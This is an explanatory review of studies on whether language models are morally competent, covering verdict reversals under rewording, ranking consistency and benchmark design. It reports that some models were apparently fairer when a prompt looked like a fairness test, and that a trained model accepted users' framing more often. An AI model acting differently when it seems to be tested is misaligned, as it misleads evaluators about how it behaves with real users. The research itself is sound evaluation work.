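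Each model would answer every equivalent wording five times, in a new conversation each time, for a total of 3,000 answers. Two people would read each answer with its question but without the model's other answers. They would record whether it favored the act, opposed it, accepted either course or gave no verdict. Separate categories for the last two would prevent a vague answer from counting as a consistent one.

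The effect of rewording would be the difference between two rates:

$$P(\text{opposite stances} \mid \text{different wordings}) - P(\text{opposite stances} \mid \text{same wording})$$

The noise floor and the reversal rate would both come from pairs of single answers, so they could be compared directly. With 200 cases, a measured reversal rate of 24% would have a margin of error of about six percentage points.

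Three people would rate each answer without knowing its source. If each person rated 15 answers, all to different dilemmas, this would take 600 raters, slightly fewer than Meincke and colleagues had in their main study. Because the answers would vary in wording and draw, researchers could estimate *W* and *S* instead of assuming them.

A new group of raters would then see pairs of answers, each pair showing one adviser's responses to two wordings of the same dilemma. The verdicts would agree in half of the pairs and be opposite in the other half. The researchers would match the two kinds of pairs on the scores their answers had received when rated separately. If raters placed less trust in the advisers who gave opposite verdicts, the difference would show how much the contradiction itself mattered to them.

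Ten professional ethicists would answer 40 of the same dilemmas at about the same length as the models, and the same raters would judge their replies. Each ethicist would answer every dilemma twice, at least a month apart, with other dilemmas in between and with the names and incidental details changed. Some dilemmas would be reworded the second time. The others would keep the same wording, to measure how often each ethicist reverses a verdict even without rewording. Because each ethicist would be compared only with themselves, a reversal could not be a disagreement between two ethicists. But ethicists may still remember some dilemmas after a month, so the study would probably underestimate how often they reverse their verdicts.

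## Whether ratings and consistency are evidence of moral competence

Even a study that measured both ratings and reversals would record only a model's answers. It would not show why the model gives them, which matters to anyone who wants to rely on it for problems it hasn't been tested on.

In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Nature, 2026), Julia Haas and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities distinguish moral performance, producing morally acceptable answers, from moral competence, producing such answers because of the considerations that make them right. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the terms come from the linguist Noam Chomsky, who separated a speaker's knowledge of a language from the use of that knowledge on a particular occasion. A fluent speaker who is tired may garble a sentence,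 and a tourist can read a perfect one out of a phrasebook, so neither a mistake nor a success proves whether someone has the underlying competence.

Suppose two models both tell the man to keep his promise about his sister's dog, one because his sister made her plans around the promise and the other because stories about promises in its training data usually end with that advice. Their replies could be identical. But if the sister canceled her trip, the first model would tell him he was free to see his friend, while the second might still tell him to keep his promise. Haas and colleagues call the difficulty of telling such models apart the "facsimile problem."

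Some philosophers would say moral competence also requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others. Haas and colleagues' less demanding definition concerns only what a model's answers depend on, which researchers can investigate by changing the case.

### Tests that an imitation should fail

Joshua May, a philosopher and one of the paper's authors, described the proposed tests to UAB Reporter (2026), the University of Alabama at Birmingham's news site. Models have in effect memorized the published moral test questions and the experts' comments on them, so the tests need new questions that are strange enough that a familiar answer would be wrong. One of the authors' examples involves artificial insemination and a very complicated family tree.

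Researchers should then vary details that matter and details that don't. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if it protects a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. A competent model should respond to the first kind of change and ignore the second. Haas and colleagues also recommend repeating each question in different wordings and formats, because models have given opposite answers to the same question in multiple-choice and open-ended form.

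No test can settle which moral outlook a model should have, since norms differ between cultures. Haas and colleagues suggest a global effort to develop evaluations for particular cultures.

Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026) test for imitation in *Moral Safety in LLMs*. They kept a dilemma and a person's demographic group the same, but either named the group in the prompt or left the model to infer it from clues. Harmful decisions rose by 4.4 percentage points when the model had to infer the group, and the increase remained when it inferred correctly. The models were apparently fairer when the prompt looked like a test of fairness. Letters to an ethics column are similarly easy to recognize as moral questions, unlike a request for help writing a text message to cancel on one's sister.

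### How much each result should change our minds

A high rating or a reversal is evidence of competence only to the extent that a competent model and an imitator would produce it at different rates. If *C* means that a model is competent, *I* that it is imitating, and *E* is the result, then

$$\frac{P(C \mid E)}{P(I \mid E)} = \frac{P(C)}{P(I)} \times \frac{P(E \mid C)}{P(E \mid I)}$$

The following figures are invented. They assume that someone starts out thinking the two possibilities are equally likely.

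| Result | Chance if competent | Chance if imitating | Probability of competence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| High rating for one reply | 80% | 70% | 53% |
| Reversal in a close case | 30% | 40% | 43% |
| Reversal in a clear case | 1% | 10% | 9% |

The high rating of GPT-4's advice barely changes the probability that GPT-4 is morally competent, because people would usually rate a good imitation highly too. GPT-4 could not have repeated Appiah's own replies to the letters Meincke and colleagues used, but it could still imitate the kind of advice columnists give.

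Good reasons in a reply don't prove that a model is morally competent either, because it can generate them after it has reached its verdict. May told UAB Reporter that talk of "moral expertise" in AI "presumes a capacity that we don't have tests for". He doesn't think current models are morally competent, though he thinks future ones might be.

A reversal can be much stronger evidence, but mainly in clear cases, and most studies of reversals have used close ones.

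### Why a verdict might reverse

Professional philosophers also change their verdicts depending on the order and wording of cases, so if this made someone incompetent, few people would count as competent. There are at least four possible explanations for a model reversing its verdict, and each makes different predictions.

The reversals may occur because the case is close. If so, a decisive new fact should end them. The researchers could test this by adding that the sister would lose $2,000 on a trip she can't rebook. If the model's advice were then for the man to keep his promise under every wording, that would show it can weigh the considerations.

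Reasonable people may also disagree about a case that none of them finds close. One person thinks a promise to family obviously comes first, and another thinks an $80 kennel obviously solves the problem. A model that learned from both might argue for either. If so, each of its answers should fit one recognizable outlook or the other, and if asked, it should say that both are defensible.

The wording of a question may give the model relevant information. A man who asks "Should I tell my sister I can't do it?" may already be hoping to cancel. Researchers could test this by stating in both versions that he would prefer to cancel. If the verdict no longer reverses, the model was probably responding to information that only one version originally conveyed.

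Finally, the model may have no settled judgment. It would then keep reversing its verdict even in clear cases, and the verdict would depend on things like the order of the options. Changing an important fact might not change the verdict.

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, ran similar tests on nine models acting as agents rather than advisers. In one scenario, a prospective customer asks a financial company's chatbot how it handles personal data. The chatbot can answer directly or, as the company prefers, link to the privacy policy. In another, a chatbot must decide whether to recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer. The researchers wrote five paraphrases of each scenario, raised the stakes over five levels, and ran each combination 100 times. They also wrote versions in which everyone involved wanted the same thing,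 so that only one choice made sense.

The paraphrases kept every morally relevant fact the same. But for eight of the nine models, two paraphrases of the same scenario could differ by more than 50 percentage points in how often the model took the action. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the largest gap was 99 points. With 100 runs of each version, chance cannot explain differences of that size.

Yet Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded sensibly to important facts. It recommended the more expensive plan in 96% of runs when the extra cost was trivial, but in only 2% when the plan would take half of the customer's monthly pension.

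The privacy scenario shows why consistency alone is not enough to judge a model's moral competence, since the less consistent model did better when there was a right answer. GPT-5.4's choices were unstable when both options were defensible, but it chose correctly essentially every time when the facts left only one sensible choice. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a direct answer almost every time in the ambiguous versions, and often still did so after the legal team had reported errors in the company's documents and the customer had asked to read the policy online. Its score implies that it chose correctly in about 72% of the versions with only one sensible choice.

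Libert and colleagues also tried to measure how often a model's choice was close to a coin flip. They conclude that most of the models gave opposite verdicts about half the time when given the same privacy prompt again. Their measure cannot establish this, because it averages a model's answers across the paraphrases before comparing them with a coin flip. A model that always answered directly under two of the five wordings and never under the other three would average 40%, which looks like a coin flip even though the model never gave two different verdicts on the same prompt.

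There are two proposed explanations for the instability. A model may have an underlying judgment that the wording distorts, or it may have no judgment apart from its responses to particular wordings. Huang's results favor the first explanation for well-known dilemmas, since averaging the models' answers to opposite questions nearly matched their free-text decisions. But averaging can also make a model look more settled than it is.

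### Whether a model's choices form a ranking

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Katelyn Wasson and colleagues tested whether models rank some wrongs as worse than others. If a model judges disloyalty worse than unfairness, and unfairness worse than disrespect, it should judge disloyalty worse than disrespect. This property is called transitivity, and choices that violate it can't come from any ranking.

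The researchers asked five models, with reasoning turned off, which of two wrongs was worse. Each wrong was described in one sentence and violated one of seven principles, such as loyalty, fairness or care for people's physical well-being, which made 21 pairs of principles. The researchers used six groups of sentences, from the most to the least severe, and presented each pair in both orders, which gave 60 sets of choices across the five models. They read the probability of each choice directly from the model rather than estimating it from repeated answers.

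In 36 of the 60 sets, the more probable choices formed a ranking, which is far more often than chance would produce. Seven principles can be ranked in 7! = 5,040 ways, but their 21 pairs can be decided in 2²¹, or about 2.1 million, ways, so coin flips would produce a ranking only about once in 416 sets.

But the rankings were fragile. Models followed their rankings with at least 90% probability on every pair in only eight sets, six of them from GPT-5.2. Reversing the order of the sentences produced a different ranking or changed how transitivity failed in 26 of 30 comparisons.

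A model could produce a perfect ranking without considering the content. If the prompts always listed the principles in the same order and the model always picked the first sentence, its choices would form a ranking that matched that order. Reversing the sentences would then reverse the ranking, which is almost exactly what happened in one of Grok's sets. As Wasson and colleagues point out, transitivity is necessary but not sufficient for this kind of competence.

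They also tested whether a model might be drawing on several coherent rankings, as it could if it represented different reasonable moral views. Haas and colleagues think that a model with many users should be able to accommodate more than one set of moral commitments. For any three wrongs *x*, *y* and *z*, a mixture of rankings has to satisfy

$$P_{xy} + P_{yz} - P_{xz} \le 1$$

where each *P* is the probability of judging the first wrong worse than the second. If a model judges *x* worse than *y* 90% of the time, and *y* worse than *z* 90% of the time, it must judge *x* worse than *z* at least 80% of the time. Only 13 of the 60 sets passed the full test, so reasonable disagreement between moral views explains little of the instability here.

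When the researchers averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models seemed to share nearly the same sensible ranking, with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking did not match the ranking in any of the model's individual sets. Huang's averages are less open to this problem because they combine different forms of the same dilemma. Anyone who describes a model's values from an average over many different cases should check that the individual cases show the same pattern.

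These results apply to a model's immediate choice of a single token. Models that reason first might rank the wrongs more consistently, but the study could not test this. It also left out Claude, which does not provide the necessary probabilities.

### A model trained to argue well

Consistency can also improve without moral judgment improving. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained Gemma-4 4B, a small Google model, to write better moral arguments and then checked whether its moral judgments also improved (*Consistency Is Not Validity*).

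The Google DeepMind researchers took 156 dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels. They used a logic program to confirm that no action could satisfy both conflicting duties as formalized. The model wrote eight arguments for each prompt, following an assigned ethical theory such as utilitarianism. It then compared every pair in both orders, and the training rewarded the arguments that won most often.

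The model was a fairly good judge of what people consider a strong argument. The researchers tested it on 15,000 pairs of arguments that people had written and rated, showing it each pair in both orders. It picked the same argument both times for about two thirds of the pairs, and in those cases it agreed with the human ratings 78.5% of the time.

Training made the model use "must" and "should" much more, use "because" and "though" less, and write shorter sentences. The table shows how its performance changed on tests that were not part of the training.

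| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changed when the options were reordered | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Reply was indirect | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Model sided with both people in a quarrel | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Model accepted the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Model identified the moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more decisive and less affected by the order of the options. But it was still as likely to side with whoever was telling the story, and it accepted the user's assumptions slightly more often. It also did slightly worse on the fables, the only one of these tests with a clear right answer. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts may take the easiest premise available, which is the one the user supplied.

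The result matters for studies that rate moral advice, because the training reward was also a judgment of how good an argument was. A model can learn to write arguments that win such comparisons without becoming a better judge of the case. But people did not rate the trained model's arguments, so we don't know whether they would have preferred them.

The improvement in consistency was also narrow. The model's answers became more consistent when the options were reordered, but it sided with both people in a quarrel about as often as before, which is also inconsistent. When the trained model judged other people's arguments, it reversed its preference more often than before, in 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9%.

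The evidence that moral judgment got worse is limited. The drop on the fables was only 3.1 percentage points, and matching a fable to its moral is quite different from advising someone about a promise. The researchers trained one small model, once with each of three methods. All three versions showed the same broad pattern, but a larger model might not. The study shows that steadier verdicts aren't necessarily better, but not that making a model steadier usually makes it worse.

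### Finding the facts that matter

A competent adviser has to notice which facts matter before weighing them. The six models Kilov and colleagues tested did at least as well as laypeople on tidy cases, but three did significantly worse at picking out the relevant facts when cases were cluttered with irrelevant details. The published estimates imply that those three would beat the human response about 41% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet), 45% (Gemini 1.5 Flash) and 47% (DeepSeek V3) of the time. The other three did not differ significantly from laypeople.

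Someone who writes a tidy case leaves out irrelevant facts and also signals what matters, through words like "steal" and "lie" and a closing question that makes the conflict obvious. A model that does well on such cases may therefore be relying on the writer's moral judgment. Kilov and colleagues also argue that predicting people's verdicts is different from reasoning well. A system that perfectly predicted how people answer mathematics questions would repeat their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller.

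But the evidence for the models' weakness is the same kind of rating that this argument gives reason to doubt. Laypeople compared one response per case from each source, and they did not rate professional philosophers' responses above other laypeople's on any of the five tasks. Either the philosophers' responses were no better, or the raters couldn't recognize that they were, in which case their lower ratings of some models are weak evidence too. The two experiments also used different cases and drew their raters mostly from different countries, so the added details may not explain the whole change.

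Zhu and Lazar are more optimistic, although Lazar also worked on the earlier study. They mainly criticize a different benchmark, *MoReBench* (Chiu et al., 2026), which grades a model's analysis of a dilemma against a list of points written by philosophers. Strong models had scored only about 60% to 75%, and Zhu and Lazar argue that this was partly because of flaws in the lists. The benchmark's rules required each point to describe something that most good answers would include, but many points were too specific or combined several demands.

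Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 check all 11,450 points and propose new wording for any that broke the rule, and a second model reviewed the changes. These changes altered 44% of the points. The average score of 13 models then rose from 70.9% to 89.3%. In 100 dilemmas chosen to favor the philosophers, they also counted 5,748 points that appeared only in a model's list and 2,542 that appeared only in a philosopher's.

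Their case is strongest against the assumption that a good analysis must include every consideration on one expert's list. An adviser who leaves out a minor point hasn't necessarily overlooked it, and a long list may be less useful than a short answer.

The size of the improvement is harder to interpret, because more general points are easier to satisfy and GPT-5.4 both helped edit the lists and was graded against them. After the changes, the small model Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0%, almost the same as GPT-5.4's 89.9%. Like the list-writing task, the revised test may be too easy to tell models apart. A newer Gemma model of similar size sided with both people in 45% of the quarrels in the DeepMind study, so covering the right considerations evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will apply them evenly.

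Zhu and Lazar accept that a model could do well on their tests and still fail when it has to find the relevant facts for itself. They also say their results don't settle whether models reach their judgments for the right reasons. Their findings are compatible with Kilov and colleagues' earlier ones, since a model may correctly judge which considerations matter and still miss them in a story full of irrelevant details.

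Newer models may be better at handling distractions. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 1,000 cases with and without distractions, such as an unrelated emotional story, irrelevant details or an old chat history. The distractions often changed how many morally relevant features a model listed, but the content of the lists stayed similar.

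The researchers measured this with a program that scores how close two texts are in meaning. This avoids using human raters, but Zhu and Lazar warn that such programs are not sensitive to moral differences. The test also assumes that the model identified the right features in the original case. And a stable list of features doesn't guarantee a stable verdict, because a model could mention the promise, the dog and the old friend every time but weigh them differently.

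### What most evaluations have measured

*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the moral abilities of language models. Three quarters compared the models' verdicts with a reference answer, such as the majority view of a group of people. Only 41% measured whether a model was consistent across similar cases or repeated questions, and 15% assessed whether its verdict was reasonable even if it differed from the reference answer. Only three papers tested whether a model could recognize that it needed more information.

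The survey's searches ended in July 2025, so it doesn't include many of the newer studies of reversals. The 41% covers simple repetition as well as rewording. Still, most of these evaluations could not have detected a model that matched the reference answer under one wording and contradicted it under another.

In about half of the surveyed papers, researchers asked models to justify their verdicts. But according to the survey summary in *Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture*, researchers usually checked the justifications for superficial problems or collected subjective ratings of them. They did not test whether the reasoning supported the verdict.

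*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) proposes to do this by challenging individual steps of a model's argument. If a chatbot tells the man to keep his promise because his sister has made plans, a researcher could ask what would follow if she were happy to change them. A model that had only imitated a good argument should have more trouble defending or revising it than one that had followed the reasons. The test isn't conclusive, because a model may also have learned from its training data how people respond to such challenges. Looking inside the model can't yet settle the matter either, because researchers can trace some causes of a small model's answers, but not well enough to confirm that a verdict depends on the morally relevant facts.
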